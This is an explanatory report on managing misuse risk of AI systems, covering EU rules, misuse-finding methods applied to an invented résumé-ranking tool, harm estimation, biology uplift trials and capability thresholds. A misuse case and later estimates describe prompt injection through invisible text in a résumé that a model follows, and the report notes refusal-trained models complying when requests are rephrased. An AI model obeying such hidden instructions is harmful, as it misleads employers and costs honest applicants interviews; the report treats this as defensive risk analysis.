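Signatories must complete this process at least once before release and send a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. They also run lighter tests at points fixed in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. Although the chapter covers models rather than finished products, makers should consider the software that others may foreseeably build the model into. For example, a maker would need to consider the risk that a model might behave differently as an agent with access to a company's network than as a chatbot.

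Somebody inside the company must also be responsible for this work. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A small developer of hiring software could do something similar by making one manager responsible for the risk that users rely too much on its rankings, and asking somebody outside the product team to check that manager's work.

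The Code is voluntary, but under *Article 55*, makers that neither follow it nor meet a European standard must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Signing the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only formal standards can do that, and the Commission had not requested any for these models as of October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

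The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) reported that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Little of this protects a job applicant. A discriminatory ranking violates a fundamental right, but the risk is hardly specific to the most advanced models, because much weaker ones can discriminate too. The chairs who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, above which it presumes systemic risk. Lawmakers could raise the threshold without weakening protection for applicants, which depends mainly on the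 rules for high-risk systems.

### Who should answer for a distant use?

Suppose a recruiter at a small logistics firm pastes 80 résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best ten. Nobody sold the firm a hiring tool, and its managers may not know what the recruiter is doing.

The chatbot's maker can reasonably reply that the firm chose this use. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance distinguishes designing a system for a high-risk purpose from not preventing that use. The maker also knows nothing about the vacancy or what the recruiter does with the list. Schnurr adds that a company with many customers may be unable to monitor everything they build or do with its system. If a maker had to answer for every such use, it might block résumés altogether, including for applicants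 who want help improving their own.

The firm has a good reply too, because it cannot inspect or retrain the model and 80 résumés are too few to reveal a small bias, whereas the maker can run one large test for all its customers. The legal consequences could also be out of proportion to what the firm knew. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry calls the rule on changed purposes a potential "massive time bomb", because companies could become developers of high-risk systems without realising it. The Act does not make clear whether a single employee who screens résumés with Microsoft's Copilot could make their company such a developer, a question raised in the article.

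Some makers have responded by forbidding high-risk uses in their licences. This can move the legal burden to the customer even if the customer still uses the chatbot to rank résumés. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, such a ban would not count if the maker's advertising contradicted it. Schnurr notes that it is unclear how far a maker must back up a restriction with technical safeguards.

The fairest way to divide responsibility depends on what each side can find out. Ranking people is an obvious use of a general chatbot, so its maker should test the chatbot for that use, then publish the results or block such requests. The firm should be responsible for rejecting 70 people whose applications nobody read. Neither would need to take on every duty that comes with a purpose-built hiring tool. Canada's lapsed Bill C-27, which had a separate assessment duty for general-purpose systems,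 came closer to this division than the AI Act does.

Agents make it harder to divide responsibility for the assessment. An agent with access to a company's email and personnel files might start comparing applicants as one step in a larger task, even though nobody chose to use it for hiring. Article 25 applies when someone has modified the system's purpose, and in this case perhaps nobody has. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on that article and could use them to decide whether the agent's maker or the company that connected it must do the assessment.

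## Finding the ways a system may be misused

Writing down a system's intended purpose lets a developer recognise misuse, but the developer still has to think of the possible misuses. Safety engineers have several methods for this, most of them older than today's AI. Each works well for some kinds of misuse but misses others, so a careful developer combines several.

### A grid of people and motives

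The cheapest method is a grid, which a few people can fill in on a whiteboard in an afternoon:

1. List everyone who uses the system, feeds information into it or can get hold of its output.
2. Write down what each of them wants, including what they want on a bad day.
3. Note what their access, skills and time allow them to do.
4. Look for places where a motive and a capability together lead outside the stated purpose.

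For the invented hiring tool, the grid produces five misuses:

| Actor | Motive | Capability | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter with too many applications | To save time | Can send rejections straight from the ranked list | Rejects low-ranked people unread |
| Manager who has to cut staff | To have a neutral-looking reason for each choice | Can upload employees' résumés in place of applications | Uses the ranking for dismissals |
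| Applicant | To get an interview | Controls every word of the résumé, including text too pale for a person to see | Hides instructions to the model in the résumé |
| Prejudiced recruiter | To avoid hiring people from a certain group | Can rewrite the criteria and see how the order changes | Searches for stand-ins for a protected trait, such as graduation year for age |
| Employer opening an office abroad | To use a tool it has already paid for | Can upload applications in any language | Uses the tool in an untested language |

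The applicant is the only outsider, and no one but the prejudiced recruiter clearly intends to treat people unfairly. The developer's statement of purpose already rules out automatic rejection and layoffs, but this does not give the recruiter more time or make the manager's choice easier.

A grid is poor at finding mistakes, because people have no motive for making them. Its results also depend on who is listed in the first column. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm together with affected people, includes a sample list of people to consider for an AI system that screens job candidates. The list separates people who influence the system, such as executives and HR staff, from people it only affects, such as applicants' families. The families cannot misuse the tool, but they may know about harms that recruiters never see.

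The team can check its list against a published taxonomy to find misuses it missed. Google DeepMind researchers produced one for generative AI in 2024. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an empirical analysis of actual misuse. The taxonomy separates people who exploit a system's normal abilities, for example to impersonate someone, from people who attack the system itself. Hiding instructions in a résumé belongs in the second group. A recruiter who skips the reading fits neither group, because the taxonomy covers deliberate harm. Gipiškis and colleagues think checklists make a team much less likely to overlook a risk, but they warn that their own catalogue is not exhaustive.

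### Misuse cases

Software designers often write a "use case", the steps by which a user gets something done. A misuse case lists the steps by which somebody gets the system to do something it shouldn't. For the hidden instructions, it might run like this:

1. An applicant reads that employers rank résumés with language models.
2. She adds a line in white text asking for a high score.
3. The tool extracts the line along with the rest of the résumé and passes it to the model.
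4. The model follows the line as if it were an instruction.
5. The recruiter sees an ordinary résumé near the top of the list and has no reason for suspicion.

Writing out the steps shows where the developer could intervene, for example by removing invisible text at the third step or showing recruiters the extracted text at the fifth. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) describes much the same idea, citing a web-security organisation's guide to "abuse cases" as an example of how detailed good guidance should be.

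The method adds detail to misuses the team has already thought of, but it rarely produces new ones. It is also too slow to use on every misuse, so it makes sense to save it for those that look serious or that nobody fully understands.

### Guide words and failure modes

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, comes from the chemical industry, where engineers ask what happens if a pipe carries no flow, more flow or reverse flow. The team divides the work into steps and applies the same few guide words to each one. Here are four of them for the step "the recruiter reads the applications":

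| Guide word | Question |
|---|---|
| No | What if the recruiter reads none of them? |
| Part of | What if the recruiter reads only the top 20? |
| Early | What if the recruiter stops as soon as enough good people turn up? |
| Other than | What if the recruiter loads employees' résumés instead? |

The first three are versions of one misuse from the grid, and the fourth is a version of another. Guide words are better than a grid at finding slips and half-measures, because they don't require a motive. But seven guide words and 20 steps make 140 questions, many of them silly, and a bored team will start skipping some. The method also fails if the written steps describe how the office should work rather than how it does.

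Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. For each part, the team writes down its function and how it could fail, then what would cause each failure, what effect it would have and how people would notice it. The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to decide which failures to deal with first.

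The parts would be the five stages of recruitment software that Punzi and colleagues describe. They note that extracting information is difficult because résumés vary so much in layout, phrasing and visual elements. If a résumé is in a language the software wasn't tested on, the software might also misread job titles and rank qualified applicants too low. A recruiter who looks only at the top of the list would not notice, so the failure would score high on difficulty of detection.

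FMEA is good at finding failures like this, but it is weak on misuses in which every part works. When a manager uses the ranking to choose whom to dismiss, nothing in the software has failed. The multiplied score can also mislead. A failure with scores of 9, 2 and 5 gets 90 points, the same as one with scores of 2, 9 and 5, even though the first is far more severe.

### Following who controls whom

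System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no component breaks. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted it to AI through three case studies: a sepsis warning for premature babies, an automatic insulin injector and image generators for storyboards. The method has four steps:

1. Decide which losses matter and which conditions could lead to them. A loss is any violation of something a stakeholder values, so a lost chance of a job counts as well as an injury.
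2. Draw a diagram of who controls whom or what, by which actions, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each action, ask whether taking it, not taking it or taking it at the wrong time could be unsafe.
4. Work out why somebody would act that way, for example because of missing feedback or a mistaken belief.

In the hiring tool's diagram, the employer's management sets targets for the recruiter, who uses the ranking to help decide whom to reject. One unsafe action is sending rejections before opening the applications. The fourth step might show that management measures how quickly recruiters fill each vacancy but receives no report on how many applications went unread. The grid listed a recruiter's wish to save time as the cause of this misuse. STPA traces it to the speed target and the missing report, which the developer can at least supply.

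The method misses anyone left out of the diagram, such as applicants who write hidden instructions. It is also laborious, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items to work through can grow exponentially.

### How well the engineering methods work

There is little experimental evidence on these methods. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its causes. They split 21 students into three groups, and each group used all three methods to list software safety requirements. The groups applied each method to a different system, either train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning.

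| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The three figures in the first column add up to 100%, so they seem to show only how much each method contributed to the combined output. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this column "recall", which normally means the share of everything there was to find. The second column is more informative, and shows that even the best method missed three in ten types of requirement. The students were beginners and the systems were mechanical, so the exact figures may not apply to a hiring tool, but the case for using more than one method probably does.

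*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), a later case study, supports the same conclusion. It applied FMEA and STPA to three stages in the development and use of an image generator, after workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight industry experts. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. For the preparation of training data, FMEA produced 22 possible failures and STPA produced 22 unsafe actions. Both found that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words coined by particular social groups. Only STPA found that the team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. However, one person led all the analyses, so what she learned from one could have helped with the next, and nobody checked the lists against later harms.

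Google tried STPA on the reliability of its own services. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This judgment was made in hindsight, and it concerns outages rather than misuse.

### Learning from past incidents

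Incident databases record misuses that have already happened, so a team doesn't have to imagine them. In March 2026, the AI Incident Database, run by volunteers and a non-profit, had 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The hiring tool's developer should also search for incidents outside hiring. A case in which officials accepted every recommendation from a benefits system would be more useful than one about a chatbot that writes job advertisements, because recruiters could rely on the hiring tool in the same way.

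The databases are a poor guide to how common each misuse is. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classed 61% of 133 recent incidents as misuse. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, put 22% of an earlier set of 869 under malicious use, and Allmendinger and colleagues' figure for their three databases was 43%. The periods, categories and definitions of an incident all differ. Some definitions include harm that never materialised, while others exclude it (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

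Rao and colleagues also compared the incidents with the risks that developers mention in model cards, the documents that accompany published models. Malicious use made up only 4% of the risks mentioned in model cards. Over-reliance and loss of human control made up 0.6%, compared with 2% of incidents and 7% of the risks in academic frameworks. The 2% figure is probably too low, because the news rarely covers cases such as a recruiter who stops reading applications. A developer that relied only on incident records could therefore overlook the hiring tool's most obvious misuse.

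Companies' filings with investors give a rough idea of how often companies foresee the types of harm that AI incidents cause. Allmendinger and colleagues found that in 852 of 1,901 incidents (45%), a company involved had already disclosed the relevant type of harm. The share was 62% for system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 1% for harms to society, such as disinformation. The share was 58% when the company had supplied the system and 24% when it had only deployed it. Companies write these filings to warn investors about financial risks, so they may have foreseen more than they disclosed. Even so, the hiring tool's developer should not expect its customers to have a list of misuses ready.

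### Lists written by language models

A language model can list a hundred misuses in a minute, and several research teams have built tools that use this ability. *RiskRAG* (2025) describes one that drafts a risk report from similar models' documentation and past incidents. The tool prioritizes risks that affect many uses or have already caused harm.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that matches new products with past incidents. A language model first labels the product by features such as its technology, field and users. The tool then ranks 2,034 incidents by relevance, shows the top five, and generates scenarios in which something similar happens to the new product. A language model used as a judge rated the tool's choices above those of a generic method in 86% of comparisons. But the researchers trained the tool on relevance scores that also came from a language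 model, so this result is weak evidence of whether the tool finds misuses that later occur.

Tang and colleagues also watched 21 people use the tool. The participants considered a broader range of risks and relied more on evidence, but they noticed that the comparison ignored matters such as vulnerable groups, local law and existing safeguards. The researchers added 13 such features, and the judge then preferred the tool's choices in 91% of comparisons.

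People also need help identifying a system's uses and risks. In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), participants who listed uses and risks without a tool barely mentioned risks from how people interact with AI. In *ExploreGen* (2024), compliance experts found a model's list of uses and risks particularly useful, but one developer felt overwhelmed by its length. The developers rated most of the uses as only slightly or moderately risky for society, although the researchers had classed over half as high-risk or prohibited under the EU AI Act.

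The hiring tool's team would do best to write its own list of possible misuses first and then compare it with the model's, because people who start from a long, fluent list may not think for themselves. Someone who knows recruitment should then decide which entries to keep.

### Asking people and letting them try

Interviews reveal what the engineers' diagrams leave out. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes 40 interviews at the Danish recruitment agency Jobindex about an algorithm that recommends candidates. The interviewees were recruiters, other agency staff, job seekers and client companies. The interviews were about fairness rather than misuse, but the same four groups would be suitable people to ask about misuse of the hiring tool.

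Interview questions should be about particular events. "Do you read every application?" invites a yes, while "What did you do with the last 300 applications, and how long did it take?" is harder to answer with official policy. Interviews miss what people are ashamed of or do without noticing. A prejudiced recruiter is unlikely to volunteer that he tests which criteria exclude older people, though a colleague might mention it.

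Exploratory red teaming starts before anyone has settled on a list of harms to measure. It is good at finding workarounds and surprising behaviour, but its results depend heavily on the instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then simulated 22,500 attacks, varying the instructions while keeping the attacker and its method the same. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad area of harm or one very specific harm than when they named something in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions.

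The simulations measured how often attacks worked, not how many new kinds of misuse they revealed. But Feffer and colleagues also argue that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find, and that seems right. If the developer tells the hiring tool's testers to make the model write something offensive, they won't discover that recruiters reject people without reading their applications. The developer could give one group only a broad goal, such as getting an applicant treated unfairly, and give another a specific task, such as moving a weak résumé into the top ten.

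The choice of testers also matters. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites research in which people from a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. It also notes that testing can be taxing, so developers should let testers stop at any time. A larger team is not always better. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a 2024 public exercise that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. A group that large brings many points of view, but five working recruiters might find more when testing the hiring tool.

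A pilot shows what people actually do. The hiring tool's developer could let a few employers use it on real vacancies, with a recruiter reading every application as a precaution, and check the logs for:

- rejections of people whose applications nobody opened;
- résumés that belong to current employees;
- text that the software can read but a person can't see;
- repeated changes to the criteria that push the same group down the list;
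- applications in languages the developer has not tested.

Even good logs leave out what happens outside the system, such as a manager copying the ranking into a spreadsheet. Recruiters may also behave better because they know somebody is watching, and applicants cannot try to trick a tool they have never heard of. Rare misuses may not occur during the pilot. Suppose 10 of the 200 employers would use the ranking for dismissals. If the developer picked 10 employers at random for the pilot, it would have a 59% chance of including none of them.

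### When to stop looking

A developer can reasonably stop looking for misuses once it has covered every row of the grid and every step of the workflow, and two further sessions have found no misuse that needs a new safeguard. The two sessions should use different methods and people, because otherwise the second may only repeat the first.

The developer can count misuses that the same safeguard would stop as one misuse, which keeps the search finite. For example, a block on rejecting unopened applications would stop a recruiter from rejecting the rest unread, whether they read the top 20 or the top 30. The developer should search longer for misuses that could kill people or do large-scale damage.

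Two teams working separately can also estimate how many misuses they have missed, using a method that biologists use to count fish. They multiply the number of misuses each team found, then divide by the number that both found. If one team finds 12 and the other 10, with eight in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they have found 14, so perhaps one is missing. With only four in common, the estimate rises to 30, of which they have found 18. About 12 may then be missing, which is a reason to keep looking. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every misuse is equally easy to find. If both teams are engineers with the same blind spots, their findings will overlap too much, and the estimate of what they have missed will be too low.

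### Signs of a poor search

An outsider can start judging a developer's search for misuses by checking whether its list was copied. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, Rao and colleagues found 64,116 model cards with a section on risks, and 96% of these sections were exact duplicates. Most contained only the template's request for risk details. Some copying is harmless, since a model adapted from another inherits many of its risks. But the developer of the hiring tool has not looked at the risks specific to hiring if its list would suit a translation app just as well.

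Another bad sign is a list that contains only malicious outsiders. The people with experience of this work are often security specialists, who naturally think of attackers first. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares 336 public reports of AI agents' failures with a test built only from attacks and finds that the test leaves out failures with no adversary. The hiring tool's developer could pass every such test even if customers used the tool to reject thousands of applicants without reading their applications.

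A developer's most damaging mistake is often not consulting anyone who knows the workplace. It may have interviewed only the HR directors who signed its contracts, and they may believe that their staff follow the instructions. An outsider reviewing the developer's list of misuses should ask who suggested each one. If every suggestion came from the developer's engineers, the list will probably leave out misuses that arise from everyday working conditions, such as a Friday deadline, a shared password or a spreadsheet that goes to the managing director.

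## Estimating how likely and how serious the harm is

A list of misuses doesn't tell a developer which ones to work on first. For that, the developer has to estimate how probable each harm is and how severe. The estimate is easier to make, and to argue about, when it is split into four factors:

expected harm per year = number of uses × share of uses that are misuse × chance that the misuse works × harm when it does

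The developer can take the number of uses from its sales forecast, the share that are misuse from a pilot or past incidents, the chance that misuse succeeds from tests, and the severity of the harm from people who know how it affects someone's life. For careless misuse, success means that the misuse leads to harm, since a recruiter in a hurry, for example, doesn't intend harm. Anyone who doubts the estimate can point to the factor they dispute.

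### Two misuses of the hiring tool

The invented hiring tool handles 1,000,000 applications a year. Its developer has run a pilot with 50 employers and tested the tool on 500 résumés containing hidden instructions. The figures below, also invented, describe the tool before the developer adds any safeguards.

| Factor | Employers reject people unread | Applicants hide instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Applications a year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
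| Share that are misuse | 12% (6 of 50 pilot employers) | 1% (a guess) |
| Chance that it works | 3% (an assumption) | 8% (40 of 500 test résumés) |
| Result | 3,600 qualified applicants wrongly lost | 800 applications ranked too high |

If 12% of the 200 employers reject applications without reading them, that is 24 employers with 120,000 applications. The assumed 3% is the share of those applications that come from qualified people and that the employer rejects unread. The developer could check this assumption by paying experienced recruiters to read a random sample of the rejected applications.

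One percent of applicants use hidden instructions, making 10,000 attempts, of which 800 succeed. Each success takes an interview from at most one honest applicant, so on these figures hidden instructions harm other applicants less than rejecting applications unread does.

The total of 3,600 also doesn't show how the losses are spread. A tool that misreads somebody's résumé at one employer will probably misread it at the next, so some people may lose five chances and others none, which is worse than 3,600 people losing one each.

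### How far off the figures could be

The pilot covered only 50 employers, so 6 out of 50 is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a true rate of roughly 5% to 24%. That means between 10 and 48 employers, and between 1,500 and 7,200 qualified applicants lost.

The range accounts only for chance differences in which employers joined the pilot. Participants knew the developer would read their logs, and employers who volunteer for a pilot are probably more careful than most, so the true rate could easily be above 12%.

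For the hidden instructions, 40 successes in 500 tests suggest a success rate between about 6% and 11%, or 600 to 1,100 successes a year. But the estimate depends far more on the guess that 1% of applicants will try. If 0.1% try, 80 succeed, and if 5% try, 4,000 do. Testing another 5,000 résumés would only make the success rate more precise. The developer would learn more by searching the pilot's real applications for invisible text to estimate how many applicants try.

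Developers often report that an attack never worked in testing, but this means little without the number of attempts. If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n tests without a success, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If all 500 test résumés had failed, the true rate could still be 0.6%, or about 60 successes in 10,000 attempts. If none of the 50 pilot employers had rejected anybody unread, up to 6% of employers, or 12 of the 200, might still do so. A developer would need about 30,000 tests without a success to support the claim that an attack works less than once in 10,000 attempts.

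### Severity scales and coloured matrices

A lost interview, an insult and a lost home have no common unit, so developers often sort harms into levels and describe each level in words. Barrett and colleagues adapted such a scale from a US government guide to risk assessment, adding factors that could make the consequences severe or catastrophic for society as a whole. The hiring tool needs a more modest scale:

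| Level | What happens to the applicant or employee |
|---|---|
| Minor | Waits an extra week for an answer |
| Moderate | Loses one chance of a job |
| Serious | Loses a job they already had, or many employers turn them down because of the same error |
| Severe | Loses income for years, or their home or health |

On this scale, a manager who uses the ranking to choose whom to dismiss does serious harm, while a recruiter who leaves one good application unread does moderate harm. The dismissals may deserve attention first even if they are much rarer.

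Severity levels should describe the harm to one person. If the top level is "affects many people", the developer counts the number of victims twice, under severity and again under likelihood.

Many companies then plot severity against likelihood on a grid coloured green, amber and red. This risk matrix is quick to fill in and easy to show to a board, but it can put risks in the wrong order because it treats everything within a band as equal.

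Suppose a matrix rates a likelihood above 10% as high, a likelihood between 1% and 10% as medium, and any loss between $1,000 and $10,000 as moderate. It marks a moderate loss red if the likelihood is high and amber if the likelihood is medium.

| | Share of applicants affected | Loss to each | Average loss per applicant | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 11% | $1,100 | $121 | Red |
| Problem B | 9% | $9,500 | $855 | Amber |

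The developer would fix problem A first, even though problem B costs applicants seven times as much. Two problems in the same amber square could differ even more, because the average loss in that square can be anywhere from $10 to $1,000.

The colour also depends on whether "likelihood" means the chance that a given applicant is harmed or the chance that anyone is. Rejecting applicants unread wrongly denies 0.36% of all applicants their chance, which seems rare enough for green. But it is practically certain to happen to at least one applicant this year, which is red. A developer that wants to avoid a red rating can also split the misuse into several rarer ones, such as reading only the top 20 and reading only the top 30, until each is amber.

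A risk matrix is good enough for a first sorting of a long list of harms, provided the numbers are shown beside the colours. For some harms, nobody yet has usable numbers for the probability and consequences. In those cases, Barrett and colleagues fall back on a process that an outsider can verify.

### Why deliberate misuse resists the sum

The 8% success rate for hidden instructions is an average over the attempts the testers thought of, not a property of the tool itself.

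Suppose they used ten wordings on 50 résumés each, and all 40 successes came from a single wording. That wording works 80% of the time. Once somebody posts it on a forum for job seekers, other applicants will copy it, and 10,000 attempts will produce 8,000 successes instead of 800. More people will also try once they hear that it works, so the share of people who try depends on the chance of success. The formula multiplies the two as if they were independent.

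The developer can then block the wording, and the rate will drop until somebody finds another wording that works. A single annual figure doesn't describe such a changing rate well. It would be more useful to know how well the most effective known attack works, how much skill it takes to copy, and how soon the developer would notice it.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, gives further reasons for caution in its draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Testers may lack an attacker's time, money or expertise, and imitating an attacker realistically may be dangerous or unethical. Models trained to refuse harmful requests often comply when someone rephrases them.

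The institute advises developers to compare their red team's resources with an attacker's and make up for any shortfall, for example by giving the team more access to the model or splitting a hard task into easier pieces. Developers may also leave a "margin of safety" between the risk they measured and the risk they assume. The institute defines this margin without specifying its size. For the hiring tool, a simple margin would be to plan for the best wording's rate of 80% rather than the average of 8%.

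Tests can also exaggerate the danger. The institute points out that serious harm usually takes a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. An attacker may still need equipment, materials or a way to distribute the result, and may already have better tools than the model.

### Uplift and its comparison group

Someone who wants to do harm with a chatbot could also use a search engine, a textbook or another company's chatbot. Uplift is the advantage that the AI system gives over such tools. Researchers measure it by comparing how well people perform with and without the system, using a separate group for each.

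A model's measured uplift depends heavily on what the comparison group is allowed to use. If 30% of people complete a task with the model, 25% with a search engine and 5% with no help, the model's uplift is 5 percentage points over the search engine and 25 points over no help. The search engine is the fairer comparison, because hardly anyone planning a crime would work without one.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute also counts existing AI models among the alternatives. That is reasonable for judging what one more release will change. But if each new model raises people's success rate by 40% over the previous one, no single release looks alarming, yet after five releases the rate is more than five times what it was. Developers should therefore also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI.

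Estimates of ordinary misuse also need a comparison with what happened without the system. If 4% of employers already rejected applicants without reading their applications before they bought the hiring tool, the tool accounts for only 8 of the 12 percentage points, or 16 of the 24 employers. The developer would still want to prevent all 24 from doing it, but it could fairly say that it had not caused all the harm.

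### A trial with 153 novices

The most thorough public test in biology found less uplift than many people expected. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence.

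After giving all the participants four hours of training in using language models, the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

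| Outcome | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row shows the main analysis, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, and it found no significant difference. The second row just misses the usual standard for significance. The third meets it but leaves out people who dropped out, so the remaining participants may differ between the two groups.

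So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% in the internet group and 40% in the other group. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. "No significant difference" is therefore a weak finding here, as is the failure of an attack in a small number of tests.

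The researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that, on a typical task, people with language models succeeded about 1.4 times as often as people without them, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models apparently helped people get started and get further, but there is no good evidence that they helped people finish.

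This is much less than you would expect from the models' scores on written biology tests, where the best models outperform experts. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and novices may not notice when an answer is wrong. Two in five people with access to the models never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices a large advantage in the laboratory, but poor evidence about the models of late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before the eight-week trial ended, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing sequences, one of the things that had held participants back. People are also getting better at using AI. The researchers warn against treating their results as a worst-case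 estimate.

Later teams can still reuse the design and use the internet group's results as a rough estimate of how many novices succeed without AI. The estimate of 1.4 should not serve as an upper limit for newer models. The trial also did not test whether a novice could carry out a whole project, because it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some of the tasks.

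### Capability thresholds

Even a perfect trial would measure only the uplift, which is one factor in the formula. Suppose ten people a year try to cause an epidemic, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, and an uplift of 1.4 adds 400. If a hundred people try, the same uplift adds 4,000. These numbers are made up, but real estimates would not be much better founded, because nobody knows how many people would try.

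Some developers of the most capable models use capability thresholds. They decide in advance that a certain ability, such as giving real help to someone building a weapon, will require stronger protections. They then test the model for that ability, so they don't have to estimate the number of attackers.

Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for weapons that already exist in some form and a higher one for novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

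A hypothetical project with five steps, all of which must succeed, gives a reason to share his doubt. If a model gets users through each of four steps 90% of the time but through the fifth only 5% of the time, about 3% of projects succeed. If the next model raises the fifth step to 80%, more than half succeed. A developer that had tested only whole projects would have seen almost no successes before the jump.

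Measuring each step separately, as Hong and colleagues did, gives some warning because it shows when only one obstacle is left. Testing more often also helps. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends tests during training, after training and once the model is part of a product. It suggests starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones if the results are inconclusive or show a possible risk. This works well if the cheap test is clearly easier than the real misuse, since a model that fails the easy task is unlikely to manage the hard one, but passing the easy task is much weaker evidence that the model can do the hard one.

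A threshold also makes a model just below it look as safe as one far below it. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a response to the institute's first draft of the same title, Schuett, Williams and colleagues recommended that developers also assess how close a model is to crossing the threshold.

### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

The institute's guidelines (NIST AI 800-1) are the most detailed US government advice on estimating deliberate misuse. They are voluntary and do not cover accidents. They apply to large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger public safety, so they would not apply to the hiring tool.

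Before training a model, a developer is to write a "threat profile" for each misuse it anticipates. A profile sets out who might misuse the model, for what task, in what way, and how this would cause harm. For each profile, the developer then estimates likelihood and impact, taking into account:

- how many people might want to do this, and how capable they are;
- what they could already do with other tools;
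- whether the model would make the harm cheaper, larger, more frequent or more effective;
- what stands in their way, such as controls on materials, and how well society could defend itself.

These questions are sensible and cover most of the four factors. But the institute does not explain how to turn the answers into an estimate, so two developers could consider everything on the list and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

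Schuett and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, had asked for this kind of explanation. They also argued that developers should not decide whether to release a model by comparing a risk estimate with a fixed limit on probability and severity, and proposed that the guidance include capability thresholds. The two requests are compatible, since an estimate can be worth making even if it is not reliable enough to decide a release by itself. They also complained that the scope was unclear. By their count, developers had already released at least 180 models that met the criteria for size and training method, few if any of which posed a serious risk.

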